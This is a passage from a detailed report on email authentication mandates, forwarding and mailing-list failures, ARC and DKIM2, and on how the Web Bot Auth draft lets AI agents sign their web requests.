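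Telling operators about a problem achieves little by itself. Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators about faulty or inadequate SPF records. Two weeks later, operators had corrected 6,931 records, or 3.3%. More corrections may have followed, but requirements with consequences have had a much larger effect.

### What each mandate changed

The US government, Google and Yahoo jointly, and Microsoft each set requirements, with different penalties. For the joint initiative, the table gives Google's terms.

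| | US directive BOD 18-01 | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2017 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who must comply | Federal civilian agencies | Domains that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | Domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts |
| Minimum DMARC policy | None within 90 days, reject within a year | None | None |
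| Effect on mail that doesn't comply | None | Delays, spam folder or rejection | Rejection |
| Measured change | DMARC adoption from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages | At most 2.8 percentage points more domains with DMARC records in eight months |

*BOD 18-01*, a binding order now published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is the only one of these mandates that required *reject*. The figures in the table come from *The Coverage Gap* (2026), which adds that adoption later passed 99%. The starting level is uncertain. According to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*, the security company Agari put adoption at 34% of agencies in November 2017, 47% in December and 81% later. Agari's count may differ from the table's because some agencies acted in the first few weeks, or because the two counts cover different sets of domains.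 On either count, adoption rose much faster than on the open internet.

Many agencies missed the deadline, according to *DHS must hold agencies accountable for failure to comply with email security mandate*, an October 2018 opinion article in the Washington Examiner. But the government had authority over a fixed list of organisations and could keep pressing the late ones, whereas nobody has that authority over every domain on the internet.

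**Google and Yahoo.** In 2022, Google began to require some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail addresses. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75%. The same October 2023 announcement introduced stricter rules for bulk senders.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that all messages from the same primary domain count toward the threshold, so a company that sends 2,500 from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain reaches it. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, and at least one must match the From domain. They must also publish a DMARC record, encrypt the connection, and let recipients of marketing mail unsubscribe with one click. The rules apply to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts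 but not to the business accounts that Google hosts.

The penalties arrived in stages, as they did with Certificate Transparency in Chrome. Senders first got temporary errors with codes that identified the fault, and Google announced stricter enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejections. The penalty for having no DMARC record is lighter than for failing SPF or DKIM. Google's table of penalties lists only the loss of help with delivery problems, though its list of error codes also includes a temporary limit on messages from these domains.

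Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figure that Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, or 265 billion fewer. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also observed 2.5 million domains adding authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of that year. EasyDMARC's count of domains with valid DMARC records rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025. No study had a comparison group of senders unaffected by the rules. But Berezin's data also shows a sudden rise in adoption at that time, and the rules are the obvious explanation.

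The fall in unauthenticated mail is harder to interpret because some senders began authenticating their mail, while others may have stopped sending or had their messages blocked. In a survey by Sinch Mailgun, a company that sends mail for businesses, 49.5% of senders who knew about the rules said they had made specific changes in response. The others may already have complied.

Microsoft first planned to send non-compliant mail to the junk folder and perhaps reject it later, a sequence its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes. It then decided to reject such mail outright because neither the sender nor the recipient could tell why a message had gone to junk, according to its explanation quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. A rejected message returns to the sender with an error, and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515"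 in Outlook.com* explains how to use that error to correct the fault.

Länge and colleagues began scanning domains a month before Microsoft's rule took effect, and by December the share with DMARC records had risen by only 2.8 percentage points. Some of that growth would have happened without the rule. A small effect makes sense because most companies that send thousands of messages a day to Outlook.com presumably also send thousands to Gmail, so they would have met Gmail's requirements a year earlier.

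Both companies' rules give some protection that a count of DMARC policies doesn't measure. Google may refuse a bulk message that doesn't match its From domain even if the domain's owner has chosen *none*. This protects some Gmail users, although Berezin is right that a *none* record published without reports to satisfy the rule "protects nobody" by itself. The owner's policy matters more for small campaigns that the bulk rules don't cover, such as fifty forged invoices in a local builder's name.

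Mailbox providers have the influence over senders that browsers had over certificate authorities. Coverage is still lower than for certificate logging, which certificate authorities can handle for site owners, because each domain's owner has to publish records and track down the services that send its mail. Hosting companies can make this easier. After adjusting for popularity, the Internet Society found DMARC records on 89.4% of domains that receive their mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those that use Google Workspace. Customers of these services may also have larger IT departments than other domain owners, so the hosts aren't necessarily the cause of the higher rates.

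### The revised standard

For eleven years the specification for DMARC was RFC 7489, an informational document, not an internet standard. A three-part specification replaced it on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The main part, RFC 9989, is *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* by Herr and Levine (2026). It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the Internet Engineering Task Force's formal standards. It describes a domain owner's policy as a "preference", so the receiver still decides what to do with a failed message.

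The security company Palisade summarises the technical changes. Receivers used to consult an outside list to work out where an organisation's domain begins, for example that shop.co.uk is a registered name and co.uk is not. They now search upwards through the parts of the domain name for a policy, with a limit of eight queries. The new version also drops the tag that applied a policy to only a percentage of messages. Berezin's reply to the family mail administrator still recommended starting by quarantining 25% of failed messages. A receiver that follows the new standard would presumably ignore the percentage and quarantine every failed message, which is stricter than a cautious sender intended.

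### Receivers that let forgeries through

A strict policy has no effect if the receiver doesn't apply it. Wang's *Re-examining Email Spoofing in the Context of Spear Phishing* summarises tests that Hu and Wang published in 2018. The researchers sent forged messages to accounts at 35 email services, and 34 of them let forgeries through. Even when the owner of the forged domain and the receiving service both had strict settings, 13% of the forgeries reached the inbox. Few services displayed a warning, and warnings were even rarer on phones.

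Shen, Wang and colleagues later found new ways to forge senders, which they describe in *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*. They reported these methods to the affected providers in 2021, and 11 responded positively, including Gmail, Yahoo and iCloud. Länge and colleagues cite a study of 47 email providers in which 37 published DMARC records but often didn't enforce DMARC. All these tests show that forgeries could get through, but they don't measure how often this happened in ordinary traffic. The 2018 and 2021 tests also predate the bulk-sender rules, so current results might be better.

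A provider can have good reason to deliver a message that fails authentication. When many legitimate senders had faulty records, a provider that refused every failing message would have blocked mail its users wanted, and they would have blamed the provider. Google typically follows the domain owner's DMARC policy but treats a failure as one of several factors in deciding what to do with a message. If the owner has published no policy, Google may reject the message or send it to spam.

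### Spammers authenticate too

A criminal can register a domain and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it correctly. The forger in the earlier example failed only because the message claimed to come from shop.example. If the forger registered shop-orders.example and sent the message from there, it would pass all three checks, and Dana might not notice the difference.

*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) compared phishing with clean mail received by organisations in January 2020. It found that 10.4% of phishing messages passed DMARC, while fewer than half of clean messages did. The proportions were similar in October 2020 and January 2021. On these figures, a DMARC failure multiplied the odds that a message was phishing by less than 1.8, because so much clean mail failed too. Authentication results were the least useful features for distinguishing phishing from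 clean mail. More legitimate bulk mail has had to pass DMARC since 2024, so a failure should now be more informative, but the study has no data from that period.

A pass, by contrast, lets the receiver keep a record of a sender's behaviour under a verified domain, even if the sender moves to another server. Without authentication, complaints about a forged message would count against the innocent owner of the domain in the From line. Judging senders by IP address could also penalise innocent ones, just as blocking the sub-agent's address could have.

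Google's rules depend on such records. Google asks bulk senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For a company that sends 5,000 messages a day, those limits are roughly five and fifteen complaints a day. Delivery gets worse as the rate rises. Above 0.3%, the sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

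A spammer can abandon a domain with a bad reputation and buy another for a few dollars. But the new domain has no good reputation yet, and Google tells senders in its guidelines to increase their volume gradually. The spammer must either take the time to send mail that people don't report or start at full volume from a domain that has never sent mail to Gmail.

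## How forwarding and mailing lists broke email authentication

A careful spammer can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Legitimate mail can fail these checks, often because a server between the sender and recipient has passed the message on, for example when someone's old work address forwards to their personal one.

### One message through a forwarder and a list

Suppose the owner of the water filter shop emails a recall notice to a neighbourhood group. The group's old address, at old.example, forwards everything to a mailing list at list.example, which sends a copy to every member, including Dana. In its policy record, the shop asks receivers to reject mail that fails DMARC.

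| | Shop to forwarder | Forwarder to list | List to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| From line | owner@shop.example | owner@shop.example | owner@shop.example |
| Envelope address | owner@shop.example | owner@shop.example | bounces@list.example |
| Subject and body | Original | Unchanged | Subject tag and footer added |
| SPF | Passes for shop.example | Fails | Passes for list.example |
| DKIM | Passes for shop.example | Passes for shop.example | Fails |
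| DMARC | Pass | Pass, thanks to DKIM | Fail, so the policy is reject |

The forwarder changes only the delivery address. SPF fails at the next server because the message now comes from the forwarder's IP address, which isn't in the shop's SPF record. The shop can't realistically add it because, as *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) points out, senders don't control forwarders and can't list them all. The DKIM signature still verifies because the text hasn't changed, and DMARC needs only one matching pass.

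The list changes more. It puts its own address on the envelope so that error messages go to the list's operator, and SPF then passes for the list's domain instead of the shop's. It also adds "[Neighbours]" to the subject and an unsubscribe link at the bottom, which invalidates the shop's signature. Because neither check passes for shop.example, Dana's mailbox provider rejects the recall notice, as the shop's policy specifies.

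Other forwarders work differently, because no standard method exists. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 email providers and four mailing list services and found four forwarding methods. Seven providers, including Yahoo and iCloud, forwarded mail as old.example does. Seven others, including Gmail, put their own domain on the envelope, as did three of the list services. Outlook and the Hungarian provider Freemail copied the From address onto the envelope, which often breaks SPF too. Only Gaggle, a list service, also replaced the From address with its own. Its messages pass DMARC, but recipients see the list as the sender.

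### Yahoo's reject policy of April 2014

These failures did little harm while few personal addresses had a strict policy. At the start of April 2014, Yahoo changed the policy for yahoo.com from *none* to *reject*. Bird's *Yahoo's Bold Move* reproduces a statement in which Yahoo called itself the first major email provider to do this on behalf of its users.

John Levine, who ran several noncommercial mailing lists and later co-wrote the revised DMARC standard, noticed the problem when a member of a church list posted from a Yahoo account and Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself all refused copies of the message. Levine's *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014) explains that the refusals also affected people who had never used Yahoo, because list software removes addresses that keep returning errors. A Gmail user could be dropped from a list because other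 members had posted from Yahoo.

The policy also affected people who sent mail from a Yahoo address through another company, such as a newsletter service. A Yahoo spokesperson, quoted in MarTech's *Email Senders Stymied By Yahoo’s Adoption Of Anti-Spoofing Measure*, said a small percentage of users might have problems.

Yahoo made the change because spammers were forging its users' addresses. CircleID's *What Is Authenticated Received Chain (ARC)* (2015) links the problem to stolen address books, which let a spammer pose as somebody the recipient knows. A Yahoo executive wrote that the attackers were "nearly stopped in their tracks" overnight, according to *Global Mailbox Providers Deploying DMARC to Protect Users* (2015), an article on the DMARC project's website. AOL adopted the same policy later that month.

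The project's *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015) concedes that many people's mail was disrupted, sometimes with no quick fix. It adds that the affected uses were a tiny percentage of Yahoo's and AOL's mail, though very important to the people who relied on them. At providers that large, a tiny percentage is still a lot of messages, and many of the people affected had no Yahoo account and no say in its policy. Yahoo still announced in 2015 that it would extend the policy to more of its domains, including rocketmail.com.

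### How list operators responded

The first fixes were crude. In *Yahoo DMARC breakage* (2014), list administrator Tom Simes describes emailing the affected subscribers and putting every Yahoo address under moderation. Levine advised other operators to suspend posting from Yahoo addresses and tell their owners to open accounts elsewhere. On Levine's own lists, the software replaced yahoo.com addresses in the From line with "Address redacted".

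In the same discussion among network operators, Herrin (2014) predicted a tidier version of this. The list would keep the author's name in the From line but replace the author's address with its own, and it would put the author's address in the Reply-To line for private replies. The recall notice would then arrive from "Filter Shop <neighbours@list.example>" and pass DMARC, because the list can sign for list.example.

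Rewriting satisfies DMARC by putting a different domain in the From line, but Dana's provider can then verify only that the notice came through the list. The words "Filter Shop" are ordinary text, and Dana has to trust the list's operator to have checked who wrote the message.

Liu and colleagues report that many domain owners chose a policy of *none* or *quarantine* over *reject* to avoid problems with forwarding.

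### Authenticated Received Chain

Another proposal was for mailbox providers to exempt known mailing lists from DMARC. According to CircleID, this would be relatively simple because large providers already had a good idea of where the lists were. Before April 2014, some engineers argued that providers would do this anyway. But providers rejected mail from Levine's lists, even though the lists had never sent spam and had SPF and DKIM set up correctly.

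In October 2015 the DMARC project proposed Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as an experimental protocol in 2019. The specification is *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* by Andersen, Long and colleagues, also known as RFC 8617. With ARC, each server that passes a message on also passes on a signed record of the checks it made. The recall notice would travel like this:

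1. The forwarder checks the message from the shop, records that SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed, and signs the record together with the message.
2. The list checks what it receives and records that SPF failed but DKIM and DMARC passed. It then adds its tag and footer and signs the new version, along with both records.
3. Dana's provider finds that DMARC fails. It verifies the chain of ARC signatures and reads in the list's record that the shop's signature was valid on arrival.
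4. The provider decides whether to believe the list.

The last step is difficult because a spammer could forge a message from shop.example, attach a record claiming that it had passed DMARC, and sign that record with a key for their own domain. The signatures would verify, because they only prove who made the claim. ARC also doesn't record what a server changed. If the list had replaced the recall notice with an advertisement, its signature would still be valid.

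### Why trust in forwarders didn't scale

To use ARC safely, a provider therefore needs a reputation for every server that signs. Adams and Levine report that even the early adopters didn't build robust reputation systems and instead kept lists of forwarders whose records they would accept. Such lists work between organisations that know each other, but not for the huge and constantly changing number of forwarders on the internet. They also give attackers a reason to break into a trusted forwarder or imitate one. Providers had to decide for themselves how many hops to accept and what to do about a broken chain or conflicting records, so different providers could treat the same message differently.

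ARC worked inside single organisations, where one operator ran all the servers, but that operator already trusted them. On the open internet, ARC needed much the same list of trusted forwarders as the exemptions proposed in 2014. It improved on those exemptions by letting a provider learn whether a message was properly authenticated when a trusted mailing list received it, but it didn't help with mailing lists the provider didn't know.

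People disagree about how widely providers used ARC. The IETF working group's charter, *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*, describes ARC as having "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". Seth Blank (2026), who had co-edited the ARC specification, objected that Google and Microsoft had adopted it strongly and found it valuable. The vendor CaptainDNS reported in *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026) that Apple and Google still asked some senders and forwarders to use it.

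Both sides could be right, because a few large providers can apply ARC to a lot of mail while most forwarders ignore it. Douglas Foster, a participant in the debate, complained that there had been no process for collecting data on ARC's uses and failures.

The IETF restarted the working group in April 2026 solely to move ARC to "Historic" status, and set November as the target for requesting approval. The change wouldn't stop anyone from using ARC, but in the draft document Adams and Levine advise against new deployments and tell receivers not to base delivery decisions on ARC without robust reputation data. Blank had first wanted to wait for a successor, but by 1 February was more comfortable with retiring ARC early, according to Blank's message in *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*. Google was still using ARC at the time and had signed that message with it. The subject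 lines in the IETF's 2026 list archive show that the group was still debating whether it had consensus at the end of July.

### What *Forward Pass* found

Providers were already giving some forwarded mail special treatment, and Liu and colleagues tested how safe this was. They opened accounts at all 20 services and sent both genuine and forged messages through every combination of forwarder and recipient. The forged messages used three test domains with DMARC policies of *none*, *quarantine* and *reject*. The researchers recorded whether each message reached the inbox, went to spam or bounced, and whether the recipient saw a warning.

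They found seven kinds of weakness. Most are harmless when mail goes directly from sender to receiver, but forwarding undermines the assumption behind them.

| Assumption | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Domain owners choose a policy that stops forgeries | Many domains that publish *none* |
| Each domain has its own mail servers | All 16 providers, whose customers share servers |
| Putting a forgery in the spam folder is as safe as rejecting it | Outlook, Fastmail, GMX, Inbox.lv, Pobox |
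| A user who exempts a sender from checks puts only that user at risk | All 16 providers |
| People forward mail only to accounts they control | Ten providers that didn't verify this |
| Mail forwarded by a large provider is safe | Gmail, Outlook, Mail.ru |
| A forwarder can safely add its own DKIM signature | iCloud, Runbox, Hushmail |

Together, these weaknesses let forged messages reach Gmail, Outlook and Zoho inboxes without a warning. They affected tens of thousands of popular sender domains, including the US State Department's. Zoho's software also misread records from ARC, a mechanism meant to keep legitimate mail from being rejected, and treated some forgeries as authenticated.

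The study tested which attacks were possible under controlled conditions, and did not estimate how often criminals used them. But the researchers found traces of similar attacks on a mailing list for email administrators, and a phishing attack through a list at their own institution partly prompted the work.

By the time of publication, Gmail, Zoho, Hushmail and Freemail had fixed the problems the researchers reported. Microsoft and iCloud had fixed some of theirs. Gaggle promised to start enforcing DMARC. Mail2World had tried spam filters but remained vulnerable. Runbox didn't consider its behaviour a vulnerability and thought it was enough to monitor accounts after complaints.

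Runbox's answer illustrates a problem with incentives. A careless forwarder mostly harms other companies' users, who can't change the forwarder's settings. A provider can protect its own users by checking forwarded mail as strictly as other mail, but it then also rejects legitimate messages, which its users will notice sooner than the added protection.

### Replay and DKIM2

Forwarding also makes it hard to detect *replay*, in which a spammer gets a reputable service to sign one message and then sends copies of it to many other people. *Replay Resistant Authenticated Receiver Chain* (Chuang and Gondwana, 2024) describes this as exploiting the signer's reputation. Every copy has a valid DKIM signature, because the signature covers the contents but not the envelope, where the sending server names the recipient. The signature proves who signed the message, but not who sent the copy or whether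 the signer meant it for that recipient. A receiver can't reject every copy from an unfamiliar server, because ordinary forwarded mail can also come from one.

DKIM2, a proposed replacement for DKIM, addresses both replay and changes made by mailing lists. The November 2026 draft of *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, would require every server that handles a message to sign the envelope's sender and recipient as well as the contents. If somebody sends a copy to a new recipient, that recipient's address won't match the one in the last signature. To add a valid signature for the new address, they would have to sign under their own domain, which receivers could then hold responsible.

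A server that changes the message must also attach a *recipe* for undoing the change. For the recall notice, the list's recipe would be, in effect, "restore the old subject and drop the last two lines". Dana's provider follows the recipe to recover the text the shop sent, then verifies the shop's original signature without having to trust the list.

This improves on ARC. A participant in the 2024 discussion *What do do with ARC* said that a receiver using ARC can't tell whether a message is a forward, so it has to rely on the forwarder's reputation alone. Clayton wrote in the same discussion that DKIM2 should limit trust in intermediaries to two cases, detecting replay and dealing with a forwarder under contract. Reputation would probably still matter somewhat more than that, because the provider has to judge whether the list's additions, such as a link in a footer, are harmless.

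DKIM2 isn't in general use. PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026) reported in August that no major mailbox provider supported it, and it was still a draft in November. During the debate over retiring ARC, one participant asked how anyone could know that DKIM2 wouldn't fail for the same reasons. DKIM2 removes one of those reasons, the need to trust a forwarder's account of what it received. But forwarders and mailing list operators still have to install new software, and lists without it will break signatures as before. DKIM2's designers work for Fastmail, Yahoo and Google, and the last two have already made senders adopt new checks.

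### A request that passes through several agents

Dana's order for a water filter also passes through several intermediaries. Suppose the sub-agent reaches the shop through a tool gateway, a server that connects agents to outside services and holds the credentials for them.

| Who sends it | What they send |
|---|---|
| Dana | "Order a water filter for less than $40" |
| Shopping agent | "Find a shop with model F2 in stock below $40 and reserve one" |
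| Sub-agent | Add product 4417 to the basket, quantity 1 |
| Tool gateway | The same instruction in the shop's format, with the gateway's credential |

Every change here is legitimate. If Dana had signed her sentence, her signature wouldn't verify against what the shop receives, just as the shop's signature no longer verified after its message went through the mailing list.

The workarounds from email would cause similar problems here. If the gateway signs every request as itself, the equivalent of rewriting the From line, the shop gets a valid signature but can't tell which of the gateway's customers opened 300 baskets. If each party instead signs a record of what it received, as in ARC, the shop has to decide whether to believe a start-up and a sub-agent's operator that it may never have dealt with. Replay would also remain a problem, because a signed instruction to reserve one filter would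 still be valid the 300th time the shop received it, unless the signature also covered a unique number that the shop accepts only once.

The comparison fails where DKIM2 is most useful. A mailing list makes small, mechanical changes, so a recipe can reverse them and a receiver can check the result exactly. Agents are meant to change the content, and no recipe can turn "product 4417, quantity 1" back into Dana's sentence, because the agents added decisions about the model, the shop and the product. They could attach her original signed sentence, but that would show the shop how much she was willing to pay. The shop would also have to judge whether the order was a reasonable way to carry out her request, which no signature check can do.

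Limits (such as one filter, less than $40, today only) can be preserved as a request passes from one agent to the next. Each agent can pass them on unchanged or make them stricter, and software can compare the final request with them. Delegation tokens work roughly this way. They can show that an order was within Dana's limits, but not that the order was for the filter she needed.

Agents also have an advantage over email. An email's recipient usually sets up forwarding, so the sender may not know the forwarder exists. In an agent chain, each operator chooses whom to pass work to, so the start-up can name the sub-agent's operator in advance, require signing and record-keeping in the contract, and stop using a firm that doesn't comply.

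The shop may not need the whole chain either. DMARC broke on mailing lists because it required a match with the original author's domain, no matter how many servers had handled the message since. The shop mainly needs to identify the firm behind the sub-agent. That firm can sign its requests after all the earlier changes, so the shop can identify it if the gateway leaves the signed parts intact or passes on the firm's identity in a form the shop can check.

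## Web Bot Auth: signing the requests that agents send

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing web requests. The firm behind the sub-agent could use it to sign every request the agent sends to the water filter shop, and the shop could check each signature against a key on the firm's website. OpenAI, Google and Amazon already sign some of their agents' requests this way, and Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites behind its gateway. The protocol is still a draft at the IETF.

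### Why names and addresses don't identify a bot

Websites have long relied on two clues to recognise a bot. One is the user-agent string, the line in each request that names the software. It is easy to copy, and it can be misleading even when no one intends to deceive. An agent that uses Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, may need to present itself as an ordinary browser for pages to display properly.

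The other clue is the IP address. Some operators publish lists of the addresses their bots use, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the protocol, explains why these lists are confusing in the cloud. A cloud company publishes the addresses it owns, and a firm that rents a server there publishes the same address, though little ties it to that firm. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive and slow to buy, and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An agent could instead agree on a password with each website, but no operator could do that with more than a few websites.

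Address lists are still useful. On the working group's mailing list, greg pointed out in *Web Bot Auth* that they are easy to get for many of the larger good bots and can help even if they are incomplete. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google also advises websites to keep checking addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement. Signatures are more useful to a small firm on rented servers, such as the sub-agent's operator.

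### One signed request

Web Bot Auth is a set of rules for using RFC 9421, a general standard from February 2024 for signing web messages. Suppose the sub-agent's operator owns finder.example. The sub-agent's request for a product page might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /filters/f2 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://finder.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
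    created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The first two lines make up an ordinary request, and the protocol adds the three headers below them. Signature-Agent tells the shop where to find the operator's public key. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, along with some settings, and Signature contains the signature itself. The process works like this:

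1. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a reserved address on its website, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
2. The sub-agent chooses which parts of the request to sign. It must include the Signature-Agent entry and either the shop's domain (`@authority`) or the full address of the page. Here it also signs the method (GET) and the path.
3. It adds four settings. The creation and expiry times count seconds since the start of 1970, and here they are a minute apart. The `keyid` is the key's *thumbprint*, a SHA-256 hash of the public key. The `tag` must be "web-bot-auth", so that the shop can ignore signatures meant for other purposes.
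4. It writes out the covered parts and the settings as a few lines of text, called the *signature base*, and computes *s* = Sign(private key, base).
5. The shop checks that the signature hasn't expired and looks for a key with that thumbprint among those it has saved for finder.example. If it has none, it fetches the operator's key file over an encrypted connection and saves a copy.
6. The shop rebuilds the signature base from the request it received and computes Verify(public key, base, *s*). If any covered part has changed, the result is false.

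DKIM works in much the same way, except that the receiver fetches the key from the DNS.

In step 5, the shop has to look up the key under finder.example specifically. If it kept all known keys in one list, including one from attacker.example, the attacker could sign a request with that key but name finder.example in the header. The shop would find the key in its list, verify the signature and attribute the request to the wrong firm. The operator of finder.example couldn't detect the fraud, because the shop would never have fetched finder.example's key file.

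At the working group's meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland raised the related worry that anyone can put somebody else's public key on their own website (minutes published by the IETF, 2025). The current draft limits what an impostor gains from this by requiring every signature to cover the Signature-Agent entry. A request that names finder.example can't pass as a request from the impostor's site, and the impostor can't sign new ones without the private key.

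### What the shop learns

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published by finder.example signed the covered parts of the request. The identifier is the address of the key file, not the key itself, so it stays the same when the key changes.

With signatures, the shop's engineers would have found finder.example on all 300 sessions. They could have blocked that operator without blocking the cloud company's other customers, and they could have looked for a contact on the operator's website. They still wouldn't have known which copy of the sub-agent was responsible or that it was working for Dana.

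Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates an agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it asks. They recommend that websites distinguish between an invalid signature and one they couldn't check, for example because the key file was unavailable. An outage at one operator can leave many websites unable to check its requests.

A request can carry several signatures. If the sub-agent uses a remote browser, which another company runs in the cloud, the sub-agent can sign the request first and the browser company can then add a second signature that also covers the first. The shop verifies each signature separately. The second signature is evidence that the browser company forwarded a signed request, but not that the sub-agent's operator authorised the company to forward it. The draft leaves delegation to other specifications.

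This works only if the browser leaves the signed parts intact. The tool gateway in the earlier example rewrites instructions into the shop's format, so it would probably have to sign as itself.

### Replay, unsigned contents and stolen keys

The example above is stricter than the draft, which lets an agent sign just the shop's domain and the Signature-Agent entry. Until it expires, that signature is valid for any request to the shop, whatever its page, method or contents, so anyone who copies it can attach it to their own requests. Encryption hides signatures from most outsiders, but a proxy that handles the traffic or an employee who can read the shop's logs might be able to copy one. A copied signature won't work at a different shop, because it covers the domain.

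The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, which gives a thief a long time to open baskets in somebody else's name. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether a signature's nonce (a number meant to be used once) has appeared before. The nonce is optional, partly because a website with many servers would need them all to check the same list of used numbers.

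The signature also doesn't cover the body of a request unless the agent adds a hash of the body. Meunier and Major decided against requiring the hash because most automated requests only fetch pages and don't need one, and because agents would have to hold each body in memory before sending it. Leaving the hash optional is sensible for a crawler, but a shopping agent also adds items to baskets and places orders, and those requests often carry the quantity in the body. A thief who copied a signed "add one filter" request could change the quantity from one to 300 without invalidating the signature.

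The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from the key file, but each website keeps accepting it until its saved copy of the file expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's sample file. Short signature lifetimes, which Meunier and Major describe as the only remedy that works faster, help only against stolen signatures, because a thief with the private key can sign new requests with new expiry times.

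### Deployment ahead of the standard

Cloudflare started using Web Bot Auth signatures before the IETF had set up a working group to standardise them. By contrast, browsers began penalising unlogged certificates about a year and a half after the Certificate Transparency specification was published.

| Date | Standards work | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Cloudflare's first drafts | – |
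| July 2025 | – | Cloudflare accepts signatures in its programme for verified bots |
| August 2025 | – | Cloudflare adds a category for signed agents |
| October 2025 | IETF approves the working group's charter | – |
| March–May 2026 | – | Google lists its agent and publishes guidance on verifying it |
| September 2026 | Working group adopts the draft | – |

Cloudflare published the proposal on 15 May 2025. The same day, Meunier (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, told the IETF's HTTP group about two drafts, one for publishing keys and one for signing requests. The IETF's record of the second draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), includes a date in April. Major, a Google employee, later joined as co-author.

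Cloudflare had a commercial reason to move quickly, because a website has to identify a crawler before charging it for access. Rijo notes that Cloudflare began accepting signatures on 1 July, the day it launched a trial of such charges.

The working group started with bots such as search crawlers, web archivers and link checkers in mind, rather than shopping agents. Its charter, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, lists those uses and concentrates on websites that mainly serve people. The original request for the group, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, acknowledged the excitement about agents but treated most agent uses as out of scope because they were more uncertain and complex.

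At the November 2025 meeting, less than two weeks after the IETF approved the charter, several experienced engineers asked the group to define the problem and the use cases before discussing solutions. The charter had set April 2026 as the target for submitting the main specification for approval. The group went about ten months without a document of its own before it adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026.

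Adoption means the group will work from this draft, not that it has approved the contents. The latest version listed on the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) page is the September one. It isn't clear what, if anything, the group decided about the draft at the IETF's November 2026 meeting.

Older versions of the draft used a simpler format for the Signature-Agent header, and some agents still send it. Websites may accept both formats for now, which makes changing formats much easier than the switch to version 2 of Certificate Transparency would have been.

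### Who signs and who checks

Several companies that run browsers for other people's agents also sign requests, although ChatGPT agent is the only signer in the AI Agent Index's 2025 count.

| Signer | What it signs | Whom the shop can identify |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Its outgoing requests | OpenAI |
| Google-Agent | A subset of its requests, as an experiment | Google |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents | Browser traffic | Amazon, with separate keys for customers planned |
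| Browserbase and Anchor Browser | Requests from their remote browsers | The browser company |
| Cloudflare's Browser Rendering | Its requests | Cloudflare |

The details for Google and Amazon come from Rijo, and those for the last two rows come from Cloudflare. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, so an unsigned request that claims to come from the agent could be genuine or forged. The shop would have to check the IP address to find out.

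Several of these signatures identify the platform but not the operator. If the sub-agent's firm ran its software on AgentCore, the shop would learn only that the 300 baskets came from an Amazon service. That narrows down which part of Amazon to contact more than an IP address alone would. Amazon could presumably look up the customer, but the shop would need its help, and couldn't block this customer without blocking all the others who share the key.

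Separate keys solve this problem. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, a tool for inspecting web pages, runs on Browser Rendering but signs its requests with its own key, so websites can treat the scanner differently from everything else that uses the same browsers.

Operators must register their key files with Cloudflare before it counts their traffic as verified. Rijo also lists Vercel, Shopify and Stytch as having released support for the protocol, and notes that Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment schemes on the same foundation.

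### How much traffic carries a signature

Meunier and Major say only that most web requests are unsigned. Cloudflare is well placed to measure the share of signed requests on its own network, because it checks signatures and already publishes traffic patterns for each agent it recognises. A useful figure would separate agents from crawlers, since one busy search crawler could send more requests than thousands of shopping agents.

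Rijo puts automated traffic as a whole at 57.4% of requests, a figure that appears to come from Cloudflare's public statistics. If so, it covers only websites that use Cloudflare, some of which may have become customers because they had trouble with bots. The share on other companies' networks could be quite different.

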